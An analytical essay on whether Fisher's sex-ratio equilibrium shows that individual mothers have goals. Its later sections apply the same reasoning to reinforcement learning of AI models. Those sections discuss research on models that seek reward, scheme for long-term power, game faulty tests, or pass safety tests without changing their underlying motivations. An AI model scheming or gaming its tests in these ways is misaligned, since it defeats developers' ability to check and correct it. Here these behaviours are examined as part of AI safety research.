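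The links also do not imply that populations away from equilibrium move towards a best option. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with fitness, as the third link requires, but the population keeps cycling. Okasha and Paternotte have a related doubt about whether the analogy can extend to game theory at all, because selection does not always take a population to an ESS even where one exists. This objection has less force against Fisher's case, because selection brings the sex ratio to equality from almost any starting point, given suitable variation. The difficulty in Fisher's case is working out what the population's reaching equality implies about each mother.

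### A quantity that a mother could maximize by herself

A mother's score w depends on both her own share of sons and the population's. In *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, the population geneticists Lehmann and Rousset (2014) look for a function that depends only on one organism's phenotype and peaks where no slightly different mutant can spread. They contrast this stricter requirement with a best response, which is best only given what others do.

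They find such a function by starting with a population in which every individual has the same trait value, z. They work out how steeply a mutant's fitness rises or falls if its trait differs slightly from z, then integrate these slopes over the range of z. If small mutations arise and replace one another in turn, the population climbs the resulting curve.

Lehmann and Rousset do not apply the method to Fisher's formula, but doing so takes only one line. The slope for a mutant in a population with a share z of sons is 1/z − 1/(1 − z), and the function is

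φ(z) = ln z + ln(1 − z) = ln[z(1 − z)]

This function is the logarithm of the product of the male and female shares, so it peaks where MacArthur's product does, when z is one half. We can therefore describe Fisher's equilibrium as if each mother maximized the number of her sons times the number of her daughters. A mother of ten who did this would have five of each, for a product of 25.

This description gives the right ratio for the population but misdescribes what selection favours in the mother. When 40% of offspring are male, she would have the most grandchildren by producing ten sons and no daughters, even though the product of the two numbers is zero. At the equilibrium, ten sons would give her as many grandchildren as five sons and five daughters. Selection need not favour a goal in any individual mother just because the observed equilibrium would result if every mother had that goal.

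Lehmann and Rousset conclude that, in general, such a function has a clear biological meaning only if the effects of different individuals' behaviour on reproduction simply add up. They mention sex-ratio evolution among the cases where these effects do not add up. In such cases the analogy can be formally correct, but it usually adds no insight into the biology.

### Gardner's defence of agents as a tool

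In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) replies to philosophers who ask whether organisms are really agents with goals. Gardner thinks how biologists use the description is what matters. To say that some value of a trait would be optimal, a biologist has to specify whose optimum it is and what counts as success. The biologist need not claim that the trait has reached the optimum, just as biologists use the ESS concept while accepting that no real population is ever exactly at equilibrium. Models in other fields contain point masses and infinitely distant light sources, and nobody rejects them for that reason. People also find some logical problems much easier when they think of them in terms of agents with goals.

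Sex ratios support Gardner's claim that it matters whose optimum a biologist computes:

| Whose optimum | Predicted division of resources |
|---|---|
| A mother's, in a large population that mates at random | Equal between the sexes |
| The population's, if it has room to grow | Mostly females |
| An ant queen's, if she mated once | Equal between the sexes |
| Her workers' | Three times as much in females as in males |

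Observations can distinguish between these predictions. Bark beetles in which several females share a mate have an even sex ratio, which fits the mother's optimum and not the population's. Most ant species invest more in females than in males, which fits the workers' optimum better than the queen's.

However, these predictions are about totals over many families. They help to identify whose reproductive success selection has responded to, but they do not show that any particular mother adjusts her family to increase it, and Gardner does not claim that they do. Gardner even accepts two agents for the same act in a group of genetically identical individuals. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, a biologist may treat either the cell or the whole body as the agent, because both choices give the same predictions. This is reasonable if the idea of an agent is used as a tool, but it means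 we cannot tell from successful predictions whether the cell or the body has the goal.

Birch takes a similarly modest view of the analogy's usefulness. Biologists rarely know the genetics behind a behaviour, and supposing that an animal maximizes its fitness has repeatedly led them to plausible hypotheses about why the behaviour evolved. In Birch's view, such a hypothesis does not count as knowledge until someone has checked that the genetics would have allowed the best option to evolve.

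## Okasha's conditions for saying that a mother has a goal

A biologist can use the idea of an agent as a tool, as Gardner does, without saying what conditions an organism must meet for the idea to apply. Okasha gives such conditions in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), and they rule out some ways of describing Fisher's mothers.

### Mothers and Mother Nature

Okasha distinguishes two types of "agential thinking" in evolutionary biology. In type 1, the agent is an evolved organism, as when a biologist says that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, often called Mother Nature and pictured as choosing the best of the available traits. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) proposes defining both types as modelling an entity or a process as making a choice to achieve a goal.

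Wilson, reviewing Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* under the same title, reports that Okasha considers type 1 thinking well grounded and type 2 thinking a frequent source of confusion. One problem with type 2 thinking is that selection may not rank traits consistently, as a rational chooser ranks options. Under frequency-dependent selection, a trait that is fitter than another today may be less fit tomorrow. For example, selection favours mothers of sons when 40% of offspring are male and mothers of daughters when 60% are, so Mother Nature would have to reverse her preference whenever the proportion of males crossed 50%.

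We could say that a mother consistently wants equal numbers of sons and daughters. This description fits Fisher's case unusually well, but it would fit just as well if half the mothers bore only sons and the other half only daughters, so we can't infer from the fit what any mother wants.

Grafen noted a similar gap in 1999. In the simplest models, the quantity that rises as gene frequencies change is also the one individuals seem designed to maximize. When fitness depends on frequency, these can be different quantities. In Fisher's case, selection raises MacArthur's product of males and females, while a mother's own success depends on w.

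Selection can even favour an option that a rational organism would reject. Birch's review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* describes a case with two inherited types. Organisms of type A all have nine offspring in a good year and one in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each organism of type B has either eight offspring or one, with equal chances and independently of the others. Type A is better for an individual, because its good outcome is better and its bad outcome is the same. But over one good year and one bad year, type A multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9, while type B, which averages 4.5 offspring every year, multiplies by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. Type B therefore takes over in the long run.

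Okasha and Paternotte point out that maximization by individuals and maximization by a population are independent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does what is best for itself, and both end up with less than they could have had. A population can also reach its highest possible average fitness while some of its members have less than they could have had. Suppose two kinds of animal can settle into one arrangement that gives them 6 and 2 units of fitness, or another that gives them 3 each. The first arrangement has the higher average, but the second kind would be better off under the other one.

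Chapter 4 of Okasha's book is about whether mathematics can justify treating organisms as maximizers. It covers Grafen's links between selection and optimization, then frequency-dependent selection, including adaptive dynamics, a body of theory designed to handle it. Okasha finds that neither guarantees in general that organisms will maximize their fitness. Wilson quotes the conclusion that adaptationism "must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

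That chapter has no section on sex ratios, so applying it to Fisher's argument is an inference. If the mathematics of selection cannot show that organisms in general are maximizers, then a population's reaching Fisher's equilibrium cannot show that its mothers are maximizers. We would have to study the mothers themselves to find out whether they are.

### Why a goal needs a whole organism

Okasha separates functions from goals by noting that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve. Functions belong to individual traits, whereas wanting, trying and preferring belong to the whole animal. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the meerkat, not the call, wants to warn its companions. Okasha compares this to how we say that part of a person's brain processes visual information, but that the person sees the car and steps out of the way.

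We therefore need an extra premise to get from the function of a trait to the goal of an organism, and Okasha's *unity of purpose* supplies it. For a person to have this unity, their goals must be roughly consistent and their actions must tend to further those goals. If someone departs too far from this, we can no longer say what they are trying to do. For an organism to have it, its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. This requires the genes behind those traits to have the same evolutionary interests.

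If the function of producing a son is to give a mother grandchildren, we can't yet conclude that she has the goal of having grandchildren. That also depends on whether her other traits serve the same end.

Parasites can break this unity. When a liver fluke called *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. The infected ant still forages in ways that keep it alive, so it behaves as if it had two incompatible goals. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did was for its own benefit would misunderstand the climbing.

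A gene can have a similar effect. Okasha imagines one that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, and biologists could explain why, but they could not say that the mouse kills her pups because she wants surviving offspring.

Most organisms have ways of suppressing such conflicts. One is fair meiosis, the cell division that gives each of a parent's two copies of a chromosome an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. A gene then can't improve its own chances at the expense of the other copy, so genes generally do best when the whole organism does well.

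### When a skewed sex ratio serves a chromosome

Okasha's example of failed unity in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* concerns the sex ratio. Some males carry a variant of the X chromosome whose genes disrupt the development of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer working sperm than normal males and have only daughters.

To see who gains, suppose a normal male has ten offspring, five of each sex, and a carrier has only eight because of the shortage of sperm.

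| | Normal male | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Sons and daughters | 5 and 5 | 0 and 8 |
| Offspring that inherit his X chromosome | 5 | 8 |
| Offspring that inherit a given gene copy on another chromosome (not X or Y) | 5 | 4 |

The variant X reaches 60% more offspring than a normal X, while a gene on one of the other chromosomes reaches 20% fewer. The fly also does worse, and its loss grows as the variant spreads and males become scarce. If 40% of the population's offspring are male and the population is stable in size, a son will have 2.5 offspring on average and a daughter 1.67. The normal male can then expect about 21 grandchildren and the carrier about 13.

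It would therefore be wrong to say that the fly wants daughters. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, although most of the fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, still serve the fly's reproduction. The fly also shows that a consistent bias towards one sex is not evidence of a parent's goal. The same applies to Hamilton's hypothetical mutation on the Y chromosome and, if the researchers' explanation is right, to the Utah family with twice as many boys as girls.

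Male sterility in flowering plants is another example. Some plants produce no working pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so their genes are passed on just as well when the pollen doesn't work. According to Wilson, Okasha holds that male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant but can be treated as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

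Wilson asks why we could not say that the plant tolerates the sterility or has decided to put up with it. People often have conflicting aims, and we still treat them as agents. If unity of purpose required every trait to serve a single goal, hardly any organism would have it, since conflicts between genes are common. Okasha accepts some disunity, but Wilson replies that if unity is a matter of degree, it is unclear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent and turn to its genes.

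Wilson is right that the condition gives no sharp cut-off. For sex ratios, however, we can ask whether the genes that influence the ratio gain when the parent has more grandchildren, without deciding whether the whole organism meets the condition. In the fruit fly these genes don't gain, so we can't use the fly's all-female offspring as evidence of its goal, however well its other traits work together.

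### Three mothers in changed surroundings

Unity of purpose removes one obstacle to saying that a mother has a goal, but it doesn't show that her sex ratio is evidence of one. Okasha's book discusses three grounds for treating organisms as agents: their behaviour is directed at an end, it is flexible, and their traits are adaptations. Only the last may apply to some organisms, such as a cactus, which has well-adapted spines but does very little.

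Birch doubts that adaptation is enough. The parts of a watch also work together for a common purpose, but nobody treats a watch as an agent. Birch thinks organisms lend themselves to being described as agents when they are both well adapted and flexible, because a flexible organism faces something like a choice between options. Saying that a gene "chooses" one version of itself over another is only a picturesque way of saying that one version has replaced the other in the population.

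This suggests a test for Fisher's mothers, though neither Okasha nor Birch proposes one. A researcher could change the conditions that determine which sex is more valuable and see whether a mother alters the sex ratio of her own offspring. If she doesn't, and only gene frequencies change over the generations, the adjustment happens at the level of the population.

Suppose again that some mothers inherit a 30% chance of a son at each birth and others a 70% chance. If more mothers of the 30% type arrive and make males scarce, the 70% type spreads until equal numbers of sons and daughters are born again, but every mother keeps the chance of a son she inherited.

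By Okasha's standard, a biologist may still describe such a mother as if she had the overall goal of reproducing, if her traits are sufficiently unified. But her sex ratio doesn't support attributing that goal to her, because she would have kept the same ratio even if it had become the worst available.

The sex of a mother's offspring may be a matter of chance. In mammals, it depends on whether the father's sperm carries an X or a Y, so the relevant meiosis takes place in the father. In birds, it takes place in the mother, because the egg determines the sex of the chick. In both cases, if meiosis is fair and nothing else intervenes, half of all births will be male however scarce males become.

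Suppose a disease kills many young males, leaving a generation that is only 40% male. With fair meiosis, half the offspring in the next generation will be male again. If no parent inherits a tendency to produce a different sex ratio, gene frequencies will not respond to the shortage of males. Neither selection nor any mother has then made an adjustment, even though the population seems to have corrected itself. Fair meiosis keeps the parent's genes working together, which makes it easier to treat the parent as an agent, but it also prevents the parent from controlling the sex of its young.

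**A mother with a conditional strategy.** A female parasitic wasp can control the sex of her offspring by fertilizing an egg, which produces a daughter, or leaving it unfertilized, which produces a son. When n females lay in one patch, Hamilton's unbeatable share of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is one quarter for two females and three eighths for four.

Imagine a wasp that lays eight eggs and matches her ratio to the number of females present. We can compare her with a wasp that always has three sons and five daughters. If each daughter has ten offspring, the other females in the patch follow Hamilton's ratio, and we count grandchildren through both sons and daughters, the results are:

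| Females in the patch | Sons of the conditional mother | Her grandchildren | Grandchildren of the fixed mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 140 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 116 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 100 |

The two wasps behave identically when there are four females in the patch, so an observer could not tell them apart from that case alone. If each then lays alone, the conditional mother reduces her number of sons to one and has 40% more grandchildren than the fixed mother. This difference does not require any change in gene frequencies.

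An experiment on the Seychelles warbler, a bird that usually lays a single egg, followed the same logic. Grown daughters often stay with their parents and help raise later chicks. Jan Komdeur and colleagues reported in 1997 that pairs without helpers had 77% sons on poor territories and 13% sons on good ones. This could have been because different kinds of bird hold poor and good territories. The researchers therefore moved pairs from poor territories to good ones, and these pairs switched from mostly sons to mostly daughters. Pairs moved between good territories continued to have mostly daughters.

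This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between families because it comes from the same birds before and after they were moved. The elephant seal study, for example, did not test whether a father's share of sons would change if his own success changed.

To say that a mother has a goal, we need evidence both that she changes her behaviour in response to her surroundings and that the change benefits her. Even a clear response is not enough, because the infected ant also responds to its surroundings by climbing in the evening, but the climbing benefits the fluke.

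Passing the test also doesn't show that a mother represents grandchildren in her mind, since a wasp could pass by following a simple rule such as "fewer daughters if other females are near". Okasha thinks some animals probably do act on inner representations, and describes behaviour that is better evidence of this. Piping plovers, for example, pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from their young, and closely adjust the display to the predator's position and movements. Dickinson would also require an animal to be able to learn that a reward now depends on a different action. Okasha considers this too strict, but doubts that any list of behaviours could show whether an animal acts on inner representations without some judgement on our part.

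### One pattern with several causes

If a mother does respond, we still have to work out what her response is for. Borger, Weissing and colleagues, in *The difficulty of inferring process from pattern*, investigated this with computer simulations based on the Seychelles warbler. Each simulated female inherits two numbers, α and β, which set her chance of having a son on a territory of quality Q:

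M(Q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q − α)))

Territory quality runs from −1 (poorest) to 1 (best). At quality α, a son and a daughter are equally likely, and β determines how strongly and in which direction the chance of a son changes with quality. For example, a female with α = 0 and β = −2 has an 88% chance of a son on the poorest territory and a 12% chance on the best.

The simulated population had 1,000 territories and about 3,800 birds, and each pair had one chick per season. All the females started with an even chance of having a son on every territory. Adults ate before feeding the chick, so an extra adult could help a chick on a good territory but leave it hungry on a poor one. The researchers varied how likely sons and daughters were to stay with their parents and how well they helped, and ran each version 20 times.

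| Difference between the sexes | Strategy that evolved |
|---|---|
| Daughters stay more often and help better | Daughters on good territories, sons on poor ones |
| Daughters help better | The same |
| Daughters stay more often, but neither sex helps | The same |
| Sons stay more often, daughters help better | Sons on good territories, daughters on poor ones |
| None, and neither sex helps | Varied from run to run |

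The same pattern therefore evolved for different reasons. When daughters differed from sons only in being better helpers, Borger and colleagues think parents on good territories gained from having daughters, while parents on poor ones had sons because this made up for the shortage of sons elsewhere. When daughters differed only in staying more often, they think the pressure began on poor territories, where parents gained from sons who left and stopped eating the family's food, and that daughters on good territories restored the balance.

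If a mother has a daughter after moving to a good territory, her response to the move shows that she has a conditional strategy, but not what the strategy achieves. She would behave the same way in the simulation where neither sex helped, and there it would be false to say that she wants a helper.

The runs with no difference between the sexes give a stronger reason for caution. In some, females evolved to have sons on good territories, and in others they evolved to have daughters there. Sometimes territory had no effect on average because individual females had strong and opposite responses that cancelled out. Sometimes the population contained females that had only sons and others that had only daughters. Borger and colleagues attribute this to mutation and chance. Once some females tend to have more of one sex, selection favours others that tend to have more of the other, as Fisher's principle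 describes.

A female from such a population could pass the test of changed surroundings by switching from sons to daughters when she moved. But the quality of her territory would not make either sex more valuable to her. Fisher's formula implies that, once the population as a whole is balanced, switching gives her no more grandchildren than an even chance of each sex would. The test can therefore rule out a fixed ratio, but a claim about her goal also requires evidence that switching gives her more grandchildren.

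The simulations also assume that females can control the sex of their chicks. Borger and colleagues point out that nobody has found a clear mechanism by which birds do this. The warblers are therefore a weaker case than the wasps, because biologists understand how wasps control the sex of their offspring.

### Whether talk of goals helps biology

*Biological agency* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argues that the concept of agency has no research programme. It rejects the view that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. It argues that this view is theoretically unsound and that there is no evidence it could advance experimental research. According to the article, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection better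 explain what the view's supporters call agency.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Okasha, who does not claim that selection or physiology cannot explain agency. Saying that organisms really are agents is different from saying that treating them as agents helps explain how they evolved.

The demand for testable results still applies to the weaker claim. Every prediction in the wasp table comes from counting grandchildren, and the warbler experiment would have had the same result if nobody had used the word "goal". A biologist could say that the function of a conditional sex ratio is to increase the number of grandchildren without also saying that the mother has a goal.

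Okasha argues that a list of functions describes traits separately, so it would be much the same whether or not they worked together. Saying that an organism has a goal means that its traits mostly serve a single end, which is true of most organisms but could have been false. This claim also has some practical use. A biologist who expects an ant to protect itself will find its nightly climb puzzling and may look for a parasite. But the biologist looks for one because they expect traits to work together, and they could state that expectation without mentioning goals.

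The agential view of evolution may also mislead people. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called it a trap because it is useful in places but hard to stop using. Daniel Dennett, who defends agential language, complained that Godfrey-Smith's book gave no examples of biologists whom such language had misled. Veit accepts that the warning needs real examples.

Fisher's argument shows how the mistake can happen. Someone who pictures each mother as trying to have as many grandchildren as possible should expect her to produce only sons whenever males are scarce. But a mother will not do this if she inherited a fixed sex ratio or if fair meiosis determines the sex of her offspring. The picture is useful for a wasp that adjusts the sex ratio of her eggs to the number of other females present, because it correctly predicts how she will respond when that number changes.

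## What the end point of training predicts about a single model

A developer's claim that a trained model wants high ratings is much like a biologist's claim that a mother wants grandchildren. In Fisher's argument, the mathematics of selection predicted the population's sex ratio but did not support the claim about the mother. The mathematics of training is closely related, but it can predict more about an individual model.

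### How training resembles selection

Researchers call training on rewards *reinforcement learning*. Take a single question with a fixed list of possible answers. The model gives each answer i a score ηᵢ, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, the model's average reward is R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Raising one answer's score makes that answer more likely and takes probability from all the others. The average reward then changes, per unit of change in the score, by

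wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

The basic training method, *policy gradient*, changes each score in proportion to this slope. *Natural policy gradient* adds a correction, because the same change in a score can shift some probabilities a lot and others hardly at all. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that the correction cancels the factor wᵢ, so each score simply rises at the rate rᵢ. An answer's probability grows, relative to its current size, at the rate of its own score minus the average rate for all answers. This gives

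dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

Evolutionary game theorists call this the *replicator equation*. It is the continuous version of the rule p′ = p × W / W̄ for inherited strategies, but reward replaces fitness. Barzdukas and colleagues derive it for a model that mixes several fixed policies, but the algebra is the same for single answers. The equation contains only rewards and probabilities, so it holds whether or not the model represents any goal.

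Ordinary policy gradient keeps the extra factor wᵢ, which slows the growth of rare answers. Suppose there are two answers with rewards of 1 and 0. The better answer's probability then grows at these rates:

| Current probability of the better answer | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

At 50%, the ordinary method is half as fast as the natural one, and at 1% it is about a fiftieth as fast. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for training models on games, lists the lack of this weighting as a practical benefit of the method in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), which is based on the replicator equation. The match with the replicator equation is exact only if training can adjust each answer's score separately. In a neural network, many answers depend on the same weights,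 so changing one answer's score usually changes others too.

### When all the answers score the same

A developer can't calculate the average reward over every possible answer, so training estimates it. One common method has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the other five get 0, the average is 0.375. Each right answer then counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375, and training makes the right answers more likely.

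If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the rewards produce no update. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time will get all eight wrong in 92% of groups, so it will learn nothing from most of them. The lack of an update therefore doesn't show that a model has found the best answer. In Grafen's terms, a group of wrong answers may leave potential for selection but no scope for it, like a population in which every mother inherits a 30% chance of a son.

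Answers with equal scores resemble mothers at Fisher's equilibrium, who can expect the same number of grandchildren whether they have sons or daughters. But this holds for the mothers only while the population has as many males as females. Two answers that always earn a reward of 1 score equally however often the model gives each, so if the proportions shift, the rewards do not push the model back to the earlier ones.

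The training method can still change the mixture while the model sometimes gives a worse answer. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and the reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for C. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient preserves the ratio of A to B, so the model ends up giving A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Under ordinary policy gradient, the ratio keeps shifting towards whichever of the two started out more common. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has risen to 88% and B has fallen to 11%.

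A is more common than B in the final model because the starting model favoured A and the algorithm amplified the difference. A developer who saw only the final model might wrongly think that training had rewarded A more than B. Chance can have a similar effect. If a group of eight answers happens to contain five As, three Cs and no Bs, training makes A more likely, although B would have earned just as much. This resembles genetic drift among neutral variants, except that it stops once every answer in every group earns the same reward.

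### Where training ends when it penalizes change

Developers often also penalize a model for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability and R(y) its reward. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term contains the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

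*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the quantity R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is also unique. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

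Suppose the starting model gives a worse answer 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 1. The formula multiplies 0.8 by e⁰ = 1 and 0.2 by e¹ ≈ 2.718, giving 0.8 and 0.544. Dividing each by their sum, 1.344, gives 0.595 and 0.405, so at the end of training the model still gives the worse answer about 60% of the time.

A model that always gave the better answer would earn the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be ln 5, or about 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The starting model scores 0.2 and the optimum about 0.295. The result depends heavily on β:

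| β | Probability of the better answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

When β is 1, the optimum resembles Fisher's equilibrium in that both answers have the same value once the penalty is counted. The better answer's reward of 1, less its share of the penalty, is 0.295. The worse answer has no reward, but it has become less common than it was at the start, so its share of the penalty is negative and its total is also 0.295. The penalty makes an answer less valuable as it becomes more common, much as sons become less valuable to their mothers as males become more common.

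This equilibrium prediction, unlike Fisher's, gives the probability of each of the individual model's actions, because a model that split its answers evenly would score 0.277 instead of 0.295.

The prediction still does not let us identify the model's goal. Judging by what the model usually does, we would think it was aiming for the worse answer. Someone who knew the rewards might say it was aiming for the better answer and often failing, but training would push it back if it gave that answer more often. We could say it aims to maximize reward minus the penalty, but this only restates the training objective as the model's goal.

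The final probabilities don't even show which answer the rewards favoured. If the starting model had split its answers evenly, a slightly higher reward for the first answer would also have produced the 60:40 split. Unlike Fisher's equilibrium, this one depends heavily on the starting point.

The same formula describes systems to which nobody attributes goals. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's possible states from their energies. Researchers in control theory derived the formula for optimal policies in the 2000s, and people who train language models largely rediscovered it. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the formula for any finite set of actions. It includes the caveat that an algorithm that does well on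 the penalized objective may not do as well as possible on reward alone.

The formula also links the penalty to the replicator equation. If training follows that equation with fixed rewards and no penalty, each answer's probability after time t is proportional to its starting probability times exp(rᵢt). At t = 1, the better answer in our example has a probability of 40%. A model at its training equilibrium could therefore have the same probabilities as a model whose developer stopped training early. Only further training would distinguish them, because it would leave the first unchanged and make the better answer more common in the second.

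### One model and many training runs

In most training, the reward for an answer does not depend on how common the answer is. A correct solution to a mathematics problem earns the same reward however often the model produces it. Without a penalty on common answers, training therefore tends towards the best answer the model can find instead of a balance between answers.

A single network resembles a mother with a mixed strategy because it gives each answer with some probability. Every copy of the network has the same weights, and therefore the same probabilities. Something like Fisher's population appears only when a developer trains several models. Suppose ten training runs produce models that give answer A 60% of the time on average. Each model might give A 60% of the time, or six might always give A while the other four never do. A developer who releases just one of them needs to know which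 is true, but can't tell from the average.

A model also uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding one answer can change its behaviour on others. Barzdukas and colleagues, for example, built models that learned to refuse questions merely because their labels differed from those in training. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, so it does not start from random variation. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* lists this among the differences from natural selection, arguing that early exposure to human concepts such as honesty makes them more likely to shape the model's motivations. However, a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

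### Several motives for the same behaviour

Training favours high reward, but researchers have drawn different conclusions from this about models' goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three predictions. Some people expect powerful models to pursue reward for its own sake. Others expect them to end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A third group holds that trained models do not pursue reward, because the role of reward is to instil patterns of behaviour in the model.

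An example that Mallen and Shlegeris take from the researcher Alex Turner shows how reward might shape a network without being represented in it. Part of a robot's network makes it more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens that part, which need not represent the reward. If the robot is always rewarded when trash goes into the bin, training selects for putting trash in the bin as much as it selects for reward.

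This shows that a goal of maximizing reward doesn't follow from the definition of training, though a model could still have one. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about rewards and AI training before reinforcement learning starts. If some of its behaviour already depends on predicting what would earn a reward, reinforcement learning could strengthen that dependence too.

Mallen and Shlegeris combine the three predictions in their behavioral selection model. It treats a model's behaviour as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence during training if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. A *motivation*, in their sense, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will produce a particular result. Motivations in this sense are a useful fiction, much like Grafen's maximizing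 agents. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains any mechanism shaped like a motive.

Their main example is a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from another model that grades its work. Suppose some of the tests are faulty, so that a program can pass them only by doing the wrong thing. In their simplified picture, motivations of three kinds could all lead to the highest possible reward:

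| Motivation | What the model pursues | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence through training | Continues to follow whatever earns reward or approval |
| Scheming | A further goal that it can reach only if training leaves it with influence | Tries to gain long-term power |
| A "kludge" | A set of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader | Depends on the aims, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

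At Fisher's equilibrium, selection does not favour one mother over another, even if they behave differently. Here, models that behave the same way get the same reward, whatever their motives. So even if we could predict every action a model would take during training, we would not know which row of the table it belonged to.

The motivation the developer intended may not be in the table. A model motivated to write correct programs will fail the faulty tests and get less reward than one motivated to pass every test. But training won't necessarily remove the intended motivation. If a model were a mixture of fixed motivations, which is a strong simplification, the formula for penalized training would apply to them too. Suppose the intended motivation starts with 80% of the influence and gets a reward of 0.9, a rival starts with 20% and gets a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The rival's advantage then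 multiplies its odds by e, as in the earlier example, and the intended motivation keeps about 60% of the influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris make the same point without the formula. They compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on prior probabilities as well as evidence, and they do not expect developers to train models until their behaviour earns the highest possible reward. The equivalent of a prior is anything apart from reward that makes a motivation more or less likely:

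- One general aim may take up less of the network than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming.
- Narrow aims need less reasoning before each action, which favours a kludge.
- Imitation of human writing can make the intended motivation likely from the start.
- Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours it over fitness-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris refer to Joe Carlsmith for a detailed discussion of this argument.

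The last of these is weak on its own. The number of possible goals matters only if training is about as likely to produce one as another. To turn a count of possible goals into a probability, we would need to know how networks form motivations.

Motives that lead to the same actions in ordinary training can lead to different actions when circumstances change. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that pursues reward should accept, but one that pursues influence should refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to change it before release. The test is like moving a warbler to a new territory or putting a wasp among more females.

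A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies this to models that earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend. This behaviour can have different causes, though people often treat it as if it revealed a single motive. A model that pursued reward might find new and more dangerous ways to get it as it became more capable, whereas a model with narrow habits that happened to fit its training probably would not. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises a related worry that safety training could improve a model's results on behavioural tests without changing its underlying motivations.

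The behavioral selection model also leaves out some possible causes. A model might get caught using a trick early in training and never try a subtler version that would have earned more, so the order of events could matter as much as the final rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their approach will help little if such effects are large. The follow-up adds that a model's own reflection might be the main source of its motivations, and that cultural processes among AI systems may change those motivations after training. If so, calculating where training settles would not be enough to predict a model's motivations.

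### Functions, goals and the history of a model

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the way a system learned can be enough to give it a goal. Butlin extends the selected-effect theory of function to training, where feedback determines which of a system's features persist, including its weights and tendencies to act. If training preserves a feature because of an effect it has, producing that effect is the feature's function.

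A goal requires more than this. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels images, learned by comparing its answer for each image with the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. A system that learned to play Atari games received only changes in the game score as feedback, and each move affected what it faced afterwards. Its training method credited earlier moves that had made a reward possible, so it could learn a move that earned nothing at once but led to a high score later. For Butlin, AlexNet has features with functions, while the game-playing system as a whole has a goal, because training selected its moves for their contribution to reward over the whole game.

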